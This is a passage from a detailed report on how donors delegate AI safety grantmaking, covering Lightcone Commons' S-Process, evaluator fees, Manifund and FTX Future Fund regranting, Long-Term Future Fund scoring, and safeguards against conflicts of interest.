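- About 50 hours is needed to choose projects without deferring to anyone.

The platform has confirmed fifteen evaluators, so a funder with 10 hours can spend 40 minutes on each. That is probably enough to learn what an evaluator values and whether they explain themselves clearly. It isn't enough to check whether their past grants turned out well, so the funder has to rely mostly on weaker evidence, such as how well evaluators answer each other's objections.

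Funders see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit money, and they can simulate what would happen if they followed a particular evaluator. If they dislike the result, they can leave at any point until the round closes and they lock in their amounts. They then have two months to pay, and Habryka bars anyone who misses this deadline from all later rounds.

No funder or evaluator can block another's grant. The platform's nonprofit and company, which will send money on funders' behalf, can refuse to handle a payment, but the funder can then send it directly.

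Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct and the platform charges 3%, both on top of the grants, with discounts for large funders. If the donor's $100,000 has to cover the grants and both fees, about $95,240 reaches projects, $1,900 goes to evaluators and $2,860 to the platform. The fees are worth paying if the evaluators' choices do even 6% more good per dollar than the donor's own would have done.

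Evaluators have less to do on the platform than at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, so an expert on biological risks can ignore proposals about AI law. The platform has no special tracks, but funders can advertise for the kind of work they want. For example, Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications through a separate entrance to the standard round, which the organisation Ought sponsors.

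Staff rate every application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it, and evaluators also have AI tools. One reader asked whether the ratings would steer money according to the staff's own criteria. They easily could when evaluators are free to skip most applications. A donor who defers to an evaluator may then also be unknowingly deferring to whoever decided which applications the evaluator noticed.

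### Splitting the bill

Charitable funders often prefer to let someone else pay first. Lightcone Commons contrasts this with investing, where early investors get a larger stake for their money. If two donors want a project to exist, each would rather let the other fund it and save their own money for causes that only they care about. Both may wait so long that the project runs out of money.

The platform's rule is that funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round. Suppose one funder is giving $6 million and wants the project to receive $400,000, while another is giving $2 million and wants it to receive $600,000:

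1. Both want the first $400,000, so they split it 6 to 2. The larger funder pays $300,000 and the smaller one pays $100,000.
2. Only the smaller funder wants the next $200,000, so they pay all of it.

The project gets $600,000, of which each funder pays $300,000. That is 5% of the larger funder's budget and 15% of the smaller one's, because the smaller funder was keener on the project. If either changes their mind, the software can recalculate everyone's share at once.

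The same rule applies when two funders want to defer to the same evaluator. Suppose Tallinn is giving $10 million and wants Alice to direct $1 million of it, while a small donor wants to put all of their $100,000 through her. Leaving fees aside, the donor pays about $9,900 of Alice's first $1 million, which saves Tallinn the same amount, and the remaining $90,100 adds to what Alice can direct. So most of the donor's money goes to projects just below the point where Alice would otherwise have run out of money, rather than being spread across all her recommendations. The rest indirectly funds whatever Tallinn wants next.

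This makes it important to read an evaluator's whole list. If Alice has three brilliant ideas and many mediocre ones, the donor may do better delegating to Bob, even if Alice is the better evaluator overall.

### Round one

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The funders he listed in July had tentatively offered about $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave at least as much, Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million, and two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them. The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, which both focus on AI, offered about $2 million each, and two smaller donors offered the rest.

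Applications closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due two months later. By November, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and announced a report on them.

Based on the July figures, Tallinn and Moskovitz would supply about 62% of the money. So smaller donors can join through the platform, but the field still depends on these two donors. The list of funders is also changing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announced that the Long-Term Future Fund is closing and that a new fund with a full-time team will focus mainly on AI safety and governance.

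Applicants may wait months for an answer. A reader pointed out that with a two-month review and a round every three months, the wait could be as long as five months. Habryka replied that the early deadline applied only to the first round. He expects later waits to average about two months, and to fall to two or three weeks if the platform moves to monthly rounds. In the meantime, some people have budgets to make small grants immediately.

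### What the process rewards

In the S-Process, if one evaluator with enough money behind them ranks a project first, it gets funded even if everyone else thinks it is useless. This helps projects that a committee would have rejected for being strange. But it also means that an applicant gains more from winning over one evaluator completely than from mildly impressing all of them, which encourages applicants to charm and exaggerate. One reader of Habryka's announcement had seen manipulative people apply successfully and recommended that evaluators read a psychology book on recognising them.

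The platform's main defence is that other evaluators can read the same application and criticise it. A funder can then see that Alice's favourite has five unanswered objections. This works only if the other evaluators comment on projects they don't intend to fund, and the platform doesn't pay them to do so.

Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 rules, the software also raised the scores of applicants who agreed to take money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors contribute too. The rationale was that each of Tallinn's dollars would bring in outside money. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million in recommendations. The fund hoped they would encourage other donors and make organisations less dependent on one funder.

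The bonus makes sense only if the outside donors wouldn't have given anyway. If a charity raises $100,000 to unlock a $100,000 pledge, but $80,000 of that would have come in regardless, the pledge has attracted only $20,000. Another reader of the announcement, who had been through the process with a matching pledge, thought that much of the matching money would have been given anyway, and that it would be odd for Tallinn's money in one fund to match his money in another. Lightcone Commons has dropped the automatic bonus and lets evaluators decide what a pledge is worth.

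Funders have a reason to misreport their interests. In the bill-splitting example, the larger funder pays $300,000 towards a project that the smaller one values up to $600,000. If the larger funder pretended not to want the project, the smaller one would pay the full $600,000. The project would be no worse off, and the larger funder would have $300,000 more for other things.

The platform relies partly on openness to prevent this. Before the round ends, each funder can respond whenever another changes their budget or order, and the grants become final only when everyone has approved their own. If funders keep responding to each other's changes without settling, Habryka can arrange a compromise or remove a funder. A funder who had praised a project for years would look suspicious if they suddenly ranked it last. But a funder who had never discussed the project could easily hide their interest,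 so the rule works best among people who know each other and expect to meet again. Lightcone Commons describes the rule as imperfect but good enough.

### Paying evaluators by the dollar

An evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000, and one who directs $500,000 earns $10,000. If fifteen evaluators directed all the money in a $20 million first round, they would earn an average of about $27,000. Habryka says a new evaluator should expect to spend at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and another 20 to 30 per round. The pay is good for a side job, but the platform expects it to fall a little short of industry salaries.

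Paying evaluators a percentage of the money they grant gives them a reason to attract money whether or not they have good uses for it. Suppose Alice thinks her best ten projects are excellent and the donor should save anything left over for next year. At a 2% fee, she loses $2,000 for each $100,000 she advises the donor to save. She also earns the same 2% whether a grant succeeds or fails.

On the other hand, the fee gives her no direct reason to prefer one project to another, since she receives 2% either way. Rounds are also meant to repeat every few months, so an evaluator who pads the list with weak projects could lose future fees when funders notice. But until the grants produce results, funders can judge only how persuasive an evaluator is, and the fee rewards persuasiveness.

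An hourly fee would remove evaluators' incentive to attract money, but they might then spend longer than necessary, and busy experts might not take part. Funders can avoid the problem by bringing an evaluator they already employ. The 2% fee can then go to the employer, or the platform can waive it.

### When one enthusiast is enough

The lack of vetoes exposes the platform to the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take an action alone, the most optimistic member decides whether it happens. Suppose each of fifteen evaluators independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. The chance that at least one recommends it is 79% (1 − 0.9^15). If the project needed recommendations from a majority, its chance of getting them would be about 1 in 30,000.

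The same calculation applies to an excellent but strange project that only one evaluator in ten would recognise. It has a 79% chance of being recommended under the platform's rule and almost none under majority rule. Whether vetoes would help therefore depends on the harm a bad grant could do. If a theory of when AI agents let people switch them off turns out to be wrong, the donor has wasted some money, so it makes sense to let enthusiasts back such work. If a project might speed up dangerous AI capabilities or publish recipes for pathogens, it could harm other people, and one evaluator's enthusiasm shouldn't be enough to get it recommended.

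Habryka wants the platform to serve people who strongly disagree, and thinks they will achieve more by criticising each other's plans and sharing the cost of what they agree on. A veto would let any one of them stop the others. Funders can still act on the criticism, because a grant that an evaluator recommends goes ahead only if someone funds it. But on a platform with many funders, each can withhold only their own money. This is a weaker check than the Survival and Flourishing Fund had in 2025, when Tallinn was the only funder and could cut any grant at the end.

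### Evaluators from one network

The evaluators Habryka named for the first round included Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky, Soares, Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, Caleb Parikh of the Long-Term Future Fund, the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Habryka himself. Most are well known in the same small community. Soares and Mowshowitz also evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. Habryka also hoped to recruit Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, who were among the people forum users most often named when Clarke asked whom they deferred to.

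A donor who divides $100,000 equally between Yudkowsky and Soares, who are colleagues and co-authors, has not diversified much. If their shared view of AI is wrong, both halves of the money are likely to go to the wrong projects. The Synthetic Mean doesn't solve this, because averaging leaves a shared bias in place.

Members of the network also fund each other. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI and $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, combines Mowshowitz's advice to donors about Lightcone Commons with an appeal for $650,000 for Balsa, a policy nonprofit he helps with fundraising. Agreement among the evaluators is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, although these ties are not secret and people who know a field well usually have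 friends and jobs in it.

The platform lets any funder bring their own evaluators, and funds and research groups can take part as well as individuals. Tallinn has used evaluators with quite different views, whose recommendations have ranged from AI safety to longevity research and legal rights for rivers. A foundation with its own staff could add an independent view. A donor with $100,000 is less likely to know a suitable outsider, and without one would have to choose from the people Habryka has selected.

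### How much funders actually delegate

The best public evidence on how much a funder defers in practice comes from the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It published how much each track's evaluators recommended, alongside what it had expected beforehand:

| Evaluators | Expected | Recommended | Average per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 people) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
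| Fairness Track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
| Freedom Track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Synthetic Mean | no figure | $3.58 million | – |

The fund had expected the two smaller tracks to direct similar amounts, but the Freedom Track directed almost eight times as much as the Fairness Track. Tallinn probably trusted some of the Freedom Track's evaluators much more, though the Fairness Track's evaluators may instead have seen fewer projects they wanted to fund. If Tallinn had divided the money equally among twelve experts, leaving the Synthetic Mean aside, each of the smaller tracks would have directed about $7.7 million.

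Evaluators had a lot of influence over individual grants. Of the 88 grants in the published list, 30 came entirely from one track, with nothing from the other two or from the Synthetic Mean. Tallinn received recommendations for $34.3 million, more than the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected. The evaluators may have persuaded him to give more, but he may also have had more to give.

These figures don't show how often Tallinn overruled anyone. He could adjust the grants at the end, and the announcement attributes the final numbers to both him and the evaluators without separating his decisions from theirs. He might have accepted nearly everything, or he might have given most of the money to evaluators who already agreed with him. In the second case, he would have delegated the work of finding projects without deferring much to anyone's judgement.

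Lightcone Commons could produce better evidence, because its funders choose openly between ranking evaluators and ranking projects. But according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders can choose whether to publish their grants, and evaluators can choose whether to publish their funding orders and how much of each recommendation was funded. To measure deference, an outsider would also need to know how much money each funder sent through each evaluator and what the funder would have chosen alone. Funders could record what they would have chosen by writing down their own ranking of projects before reading any evaluations, as a judge in an advice experiment gives a first estimate before seeing any advice.

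## Regranting programmes and staffed funds

Funders using the S-Process still have to choose among evaluators and say how much money each should direct. Donors who want to do less can hand over the whole choice. They can give budgets to named individuals, called regrantors, who each spend at their own discretion, or they can give to a staffed fund, where a standing team decides together which applications to accept.

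### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund pioneered regranting in 2022, mostly with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, its launch announcement, argued that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. The fund started with 21 regrantors in February and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. It set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial.

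Regrantors sent each proposed grant to the fund's staff, who checked it for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community, and approved it unless they found a problem. The process usually took less than 72 hours, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The staff approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm.

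The fund also held an open call for applications, and its staff made some grants directly. By June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments:

| Method | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while eleven grants of at least $500,000 made up $23 million of the $31 million. One regrant, of up to $250,000, was for AI Impacts to rerun its survey of AI researchers.

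Beckstead and colleagues were more excited about regranting than about the other two methods. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, not counting the regrantors' own time. Most regrants went to projects that the staff wouldn't otherwise have known about. But the staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. So the fund mainly used regrantors to find projects, and relied on their judgement for only about $6 million of the regrants.

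FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's team resigned the same day and warned grantees that the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments. Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that Korbinian Kettnaker had begun a PhD at Cambridge in October 2022 expecting a $158,000 grant from the fund. The money never arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source, and he left the next day.

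Grantees who had already received money worried that they would have to return it, because a bankrupt company can sue to recover some recent payments for its creditors. One lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen people with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. *FTX Fallout Continues* (Baird, 2024) reports that Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to repay about $26.8 million. For most other grantees, the legal threat seems to have ended in November 2024, when the deadline for new claims passed (*The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*). The Aceso Under Glass blogger still had about $6,000 of a $33,000 grant and decided that keeping stolen money would be wrong even if it was legal (*FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*).

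The Future Fund let more than 100 people choose grants, all paid for from one man's fortune. Having many regrantors limits the damage from any one regrantor's bad judgement, but it doesn't protect grantees if the donor funding all of them fails.

### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund copied the model in 2023 but let anyone donate. Its founder, Austin Chen, came from Manifold Markets, a company that had received a $1 million investment through the Future Fund's regranting. Donors can support Manifund's programme as a whole, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate their own. After that, a grant goes through four steps:

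1. A regrantor finds a project through their own contacts or picks one from the public proposals on Manifund's website.
2. The regrantor decides alone how much to give, and publishes the amount and the reasons under their own name.
3. Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its mission. Manifund reserves the right to veto a grant for any reason but promises to defer strongly to regrantors.
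4. Manifund pays the grantee, in less than a week if the matter is urgent.

Regrantors' budgets ranged from $50,000 to $400,000 in the early rounds and started at about $100,000 in 2025. The donor with $100,000 could therefore fund one regrantor's whole budget. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its own costs, which would add $5,000.

Most regrantors have full-time jobs in AI safety, and Manifund would like them to spend at least five hours a month on grants. In the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, 13 regrantors made nearly all of the 146 grants, or about 11 each. A regrantor who just met the target would have spent six to seven hours per grant, including time spent finding the project.

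Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every grant, which makes it possible to see where the money went. Since 2023 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, including $2 million in the 2025 cycle. Three quarters of the grants in that cycle were for about $10,000 or less. But eight projects received more than half of the money:

| Project | Total from regrantors | Number of regrantors | Share from the largest giver |
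|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (research on the transition to superintelligent AI) | $365,000 | 5 | 55% |
| Lyptus Research (a new safety research group in Sydney) | $150,000 | 1 | 100% |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | 37% |
| Apart Research (training for new researchers) | $115,000 | 4 | 87% |
| A feature film about humans gradually losing power | $100,000 | 2 | 97% |
| AI Digest (interactive explainers) | $97,000 | 4 | 74% |
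| Research on acausal interactions between AI systems | $80,000 | 3 | 50% |
| A fellowship for AI bloggers | $70,000 | 2 | 86% |

Seven of these eight projects had more than one regrantor backing them, but that count overstates how much the regrantors agreed. One of Apart's four backers gave $50, and the film had one main backer and another who gave about $3,000. Forethought and Lightcone Infrastructure are better examples of agreement, since at least two regrantors gave each of them $50,000 or more.

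Regrantors also influence each other. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* says that Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd gave to the research group Timaeus partly because Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had funded and endorsed it. In March 2026 four regrantors gave Transluce, another research group, $10,000 each, which looks more like coordination than four separate searches. Joel Becker, the only regrantor to back Lyptus, wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of it.

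The regrantors used their freedom in different ways. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Becker together gave away about 40% of the money. Kidd made 38 grants that averaged less than $6,000, many for travel or small research projects, while Alexandra Bates made two grants of $50,000. The smaller projects included an AI safety musical and a pilot experiment on reducing the need for sleep, both of which a committee might well have turned down.

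### Manifund's review of its own grants

Manifund asked a new employee, Jesse Richardson, to discuss three grants that it liked and three that seemed a poorer fit for regranting. Richardson did so in *What makes a good "regrant"?* and described his opinions as low-confidence.

His best example was Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. Four regrantors gave it $143,200 in 2023, before anyone else had funded its research, so it could start months earlier. Hubinger, who gave the most, had already mentored its founder. Donors could learn from public sources that Hubinger was a good researcher, but they needed him to tell them which of his former students was worth funding.

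The other two favourite grants were smaller. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, received $37,000 when its annual budget was $35,000, and later covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media did. The researcher Gavin Leech received $9,000 to update a review of AI safety research, and other donors then added $17,000. Nanda, who had helped to fund the review, was less sure than Richardson that it was a particularly good grant.

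The three poorer fits were much larger:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the Future Fund, gave $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark. Richardson worried that it might speed up AI capabilities, but too little information was public to tell.
- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson thought that donors who wanted to support the Center could have given to it directly. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only a couple of weeks old and that an earlier grant of his would have been a fairer example.
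- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy organisation that Richardson feared was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. Gleave stood by the grant, since few other groups in the EU had any influence on AI policy and this one couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

Chen said he wasn't calling these three grants bad. Manifund wanted to know whether regranting had funded projects that other funders would have missed, and an established organisation can usually raise money elsewhere. By that standard the result is a little worrying, because the three poorer fits received $550,000, compared with $189,200 for the three favourites. Chen noticed that the poorer fits tended to be large grants from one very busy regrantor to a well-funded organisation.

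Manifund deserves credit for criticising its own regrantors by name and printing their replies. But it was judging its own programme in a post that also asked for donations, and six hand-picked grants can't show how well the typical regrant turned out.

### How staffed funds decide

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was the main staffed fund open to small donors who cared about AI risk. It made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, between 2017 and 2026. Most of its managers had other jobs in the field, and they followed a fixed procedure.

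One manager, the principal investigator, read the application closely and often interviewed the applicant. According to a description quoted by the Animal Welfare Fund, a sister fund, this manager might also contact references or consult outside experts. The principal investigator then wrote a short assessment and scored the application from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the grant went ahead if the average was high enough. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* reported a threshold of 2.9 in 2023, up from 2.0 to 2.5 in earlier years.

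Averaging scores gives a strong opponent a lot of power. If three managers give a project the maximum of +5 and a fourth gives it −5, the average is 2.5, so the project fails at a threshold of 2.9. Any one of the three could have funded it alone as a regrantor. Milder doubts can also stop a project from being funded. Scores of +5, +2 and +1 average 2.7, which would have passed under the older thresholds but not under the 2023 one.

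The scores mostly reflected the managers' judgement rather than calculation. In a discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 grants, one manager guessed that managers explicitly estimated costs and benefits for only 5% to 20% of applications.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that owned the fund, carried out its own checks before paying, so the managers' decisions were formally only recommendations (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The charity could also influence grants without rejecting any. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the manager announcing the fund's closure in August 2026 wrote that some of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals, companies and groups working near politics, had created legal and reputational risks for the charity. Over time, the manager had begun to take these risks into account when deciding which grants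 to consider.

Donors had no vote on what happened to the remaining money, about $3.7 million. The managers decided to spend about three quarters of it on existing applications and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to the new Transformative AI Fund. They didn't give the new fund the old name, because they thought the old fund's record mainly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, agreed in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it couldn't apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one.

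The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and at first had roughly the same staff. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes nearly the same procedure as the Long-Term Future Fund's, with a threshold between 2.5 and 3 followed by checks from other reviewers. According to *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund*, a board of senior researchers and grantmakers is also supposed to meet regularly to examine how the fund made past decisions.

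Coefficient Giving, by contrast, usually looks for grantees itself instead of waiting for applications. It also holds some open calls, and in those for training programmes and events it promises a decision within three months. In an earlier call, when it was still named Open Philanthropy, it asked applicants to start with a short expression of interest. A grant usually needs approval from only the investigator and one other person, so the procedure is closer to regranting than to the Long-Term Future Fund's vote, though the funder can still overrule both people.

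### What donors find out afterwards

Donors who give through Manifund can see who made each grant, how much it was for and usually why it was made. The Long-Term Future Fund published detailed reasons in its early years and still names grantees in a public database, but it hasn't issued a narrative report on any grants made after March 2024. Donors to the ARM Fund know less, because the ARM Fund has promised detailed grant announcements "soon" on its home page, but Manifund could find none as of November 2026.

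Coefficient Giving publishes a database of hundreds of grants, but some of its largest are missing. The missing grants include $160 million for the AI safety organisation Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, both of which Coefficient has announced elsewhere. Donors too small to give through Coefficient can still use the database to see what its staff like to fund.

The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* asks donors to judge the fund by those reports rather than its launch post. By 1 November, the fund hadn't published any of its grants.

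### Speed, scrutiny and variety

Manifund presents speed as one of regranting's main advantages, and it pays grants faster than the six to eight weeks the Transformative AI Fund aims for. But a staffed organisation can be just as fast with small grants. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in AI safety, takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000, and had made 1,276 grants of all sizes by November 2026. The speed of a decision depends at least as much on the grant's size and how much checking the funder wants as on whether one person decides.

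A team scrutinises each grant more closely than a single regrantor does, if the other members read the application and know the subject. A regrantor who has worked with an applicant may know more than a committee of strangers. But the regrantor may also like the applicant too much to notice a weakness, and nobody else has to agree before the money goes out. As on Lightcone Commons, letting one person decide is riskiest for projects that could harm other people, especially if they are confidential and outsiders can't check them.

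Grantmakers disagree about whether the people choosing grants should do it full time. The manager who announced the Long-Term Future Fund's closure thought that full-time grantmakers struggle to understand any area deeply because they spend so little time doing research or building organisations. The Transformative AI Fund has hired a full-time head, reasoning that staff who see thousands of applications learn what the field lacks and can answer applicants reliably. Both may be right, since finding a strange new research idea takes different skills from running a dependable application system.

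Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* also argues for part-timers on the grounds that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible, because most experts know a few excellent projects that nobody else has noticed. But if it is true, a regrantor's second $100,000 will probably also be worse than their first. Manifund plans to give more money to regrantors who choose well, but this would be a reason to find new ones instead.

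In principle, regranting should also produce more varied grants than a team that averages its scores, but the variety depends on who the regrantors are. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists several staff of Anthropic and DeepMind, five founders whom Manifund funded early on, and two people who also evaluate grants for Lightcone Commons. Manifund says it would like more people with contacts in other fields and countries. Regrantors who know the same people can also each wait for someone else to fund a project. Chen recalled a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, in which everyone thought the two were obviously good but nobody was sure they should spend their own budget on them.

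Regranting's clearest advantage is that donors can trace a decision to a person. If the donor with $100,000 gives to Kidd's budget and dislikes the results, they can read his reasons and choose someone else next year. The Long-Term Future Fund approved grants by averaging its managers' votes, and donors couldn't tell from the database which managers had opposed a grant. But regranting only has this advantage if the regrantors are named publicly. The Future Fund kept its list of regrantors private, so outsiders couldn't track anyone's choices.

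### Why it is hard to tell which form works better

Regranting programmes and staffed funds both mostly offer success stories as evidence. Manifund calculates that its $143,000 grant to Timaeus is now worth $7.6 million, a 53-fold increase and more than the $5.2 million it counts as its entire regranting budget so far. The calculation treats the grant as an early stake in a start-up and uses Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, with which Timaeus later merged, to value that stake.

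This shows that the regrantors spotted something early that the field's largest funder later wanted, but not that the research has made AI safer. If Coefficient has misjudged Resolution, the 53-fold return measures only how well the regrantors predicted its funding decision. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found its later funding without Manifund, so the grant may have given it a few months' head start rather than made the whole organisation possible. Manifund also chose the example after seeing how some 200 projects had turned out, and took its list of top successes mostly from a ranking it had asked an AI system to produce.

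The Long-Term Future Fund's successor likewise credits the fund with giving many good organisations their first funding, but doesn't estimate how many would have started anyway. The Future Fund did list its expectations and grade itself against them, but only four months after launching. It judged that regrantors had wasted less money than it had feared, and that it was too early to say whether the new projects would succeed.

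A donor needs to know both how well a fund chooses projects and how much its money helps them, but comparing the projects it accepted with those it rejected mixes the two. Suppose 100 projects apply. Without a grant, 50 of them would succeed 40% of the time and the other 50 would succeed 10% of the time. If the fund gives all its money to the stronger 50 and the money makes no difference, 20 funded projects and 5 rejected ones succeed, so the grants seem to have quadrupled the success rate. A fund that chose at random could produce the same gap if its grants quadrupled a project's chances.

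Rejected projects are also hard to follow. Some find another funder, which makes the first fund's grants look less useful than they were, and others disappear. Regranting has no proper list of rejections, because regrantors often approach people who never applied. Manifund's website shows proposals that nobody funded, but the regrantors may not have read them.

A fund that keeps its scores could compare projects just above the threshold with those just below it, since a project that averaged 2.95 is probably about as good as one that averaged 2.85. But these funds expect most of their value to come from a few great successes. If one project in a hundred is a great success, and the fund compares 50 projects on each side of the threshold, there is about a 37% chance that neither group contains one (0.99^100). The comparison would also leave out the applications that the fund liked most.

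The Future Fund came closest to a proper experiment. It partly randomised who received their own budget and who could only recommend grants to the staff, so it might have been able to compare the two groups' choices. It planned to review the programme after the trial ended in autumn 2022, but FTX collapsed before the fund published a comparison.

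## Safeguards and conflicts of interest in delegated grantmaking

Donors can rarely judge grantmakers by their results, so they must rely on rules that make bad grants less likely or easier to notice. Seven are common: several independent evaluators, disclosure and recusal, published reasons, the donor's freedom to leave, term limits, later reviews of results, and written scoring criteria. Good evidence shows that combining several people's judgements improves accuracy. Support for the other six comes mostly from argument, or from evidence from very different settings.

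### Several evaluators

Using several evaluators protects donors from one person's bad judgement. Each evaluator scores the same application separately, and the fund combines the scores. The best evidence for this method comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. The method is harder to test on grants, because nobody knows the right score.

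If each evaluator's score is typically off by 2 points on the Long-Term Future Fund's scale from −5 to +5, the average of four independent scores would typically be off by 1 point. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the evaluators read the same blogs, the average would typically be off by about 1.6 points. The fund's other managers scored an application after the principal investigator had, which probably made their scores less independent. A fund can easily reduce this problem by hiding the first score until everyone has given their own.

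The main drawback is time, since four readers need about four times as many hours as one. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That may be one reason Coefficient Giving requires so few people to approve a grant.

### Disclosure and recusal

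Grantmakers may favour applicants they like, live with or hope to work for. They can disclose the relationship to colleagues or donors, or recuse themselves from the decision. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund once said that, under its norms, managers would definitely recuse themselves over a romantic relationship, very likely over an employment or housing relationship, and probably over a close friendship. With weaker ties, they would normally disclose the relationship and still take part. Two researchers who knew each other from conferences could therefore recommend grants to each other.

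Recusal can exclude the person who knows most about a project. Evan Hubinger had mentored the founder of Timaeus before he gave it the largest of its first regrants, so a strict recusal rule might have excluded the regrantor best placed to judge it. The same rule would have stopped Dan Hendrycks from funding a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Funds can ban regrantors from funding organisations they run while still letting them fund people they have mentored, because it is easy to check whether someone runs an organisation.

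Disclosure is less demanding but may not work. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A donor who reads that a grantmaker is friends with an applicant would face the same difficulty, because they still wouldn't know how much to discount the grantmaker's judgment.

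METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a more demanding rule for conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes its policy, which tells staff to write down every potential conflict in full and then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". A grantmaking fund could use the same test, though its staff would still have to guess what an outsider would think.

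### Published reasons

Having to explain its grants makes it harder for a fund to hide carelessness or favouritism. Manifund's regrantors publish their reasons under their own names, while Coefficient Giving's public database omits some of its largest grants. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources in one database, which helps outsiders see who funds whom but may not show the reasons for each grant.

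Writing up the reasons for a grant takes time that grantmakers could spend evaluating applications. Some reasons have to stay private, such as doubts about an applicant's health or honesty. A grantmaker who must defend every choice in public may also avoid projects that sound silly, including the few that would have turned out very well. Published reasons usually cover only successful applications, so readers can't tell whether the fund rejected better ones.

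Publishing reasons plausibly improves grants, but there is little direct evidence for this in this field. The benefit is clearer for donors choosing between grantmakers. Goldman advised novices to watch how experts answer objections, which donors can do only if the experts explain their reasons where others can reply.

### Freedom to leave and term limits

If donors can leave easily, a fund that gets worse will lose money. Lightcone Commons lets funders leave at any time before a round closes, and Manifund's donors can choose another regrantor next year. But leaving doesn't recover money that a fund has already spent, and it puts pressure on a fund only if the donor supplies a significant share of its money. A donor with $100,000 would supply 0.01% of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to give in 2026. When donors can leave easily, it is also harder for grantees to plan, since a group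 that hires researchers for three years needs funders who will stay that long.

Term limits protect against entrenchment, where the same few people fund their friends for a decade and applicants learn to please them. AI safety funds tend to use renewable appointments instead. Manifund gives regrantors a budget for one cycle and then decides whether to renew it. A strict limit would be hard to sustain in such a small field. If each of the 30 to 60 grantmakers Hazell estimates had to leave after five years, the field would need to train 6 to 12 replacements a year even if it didn't grow.

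A limit at one fund wouldn't necessarily bring in new people either. Soares and Mowshowitz, for example, have evaluated grants for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Hazell left Coefficient after two and a half years to work on grantmaking strategy at the Astralis Foundation, another AI safety funder. This overlap spreads experience between funders but keeps decisions within the same group of people.

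### Later reviews and Giving What We Can

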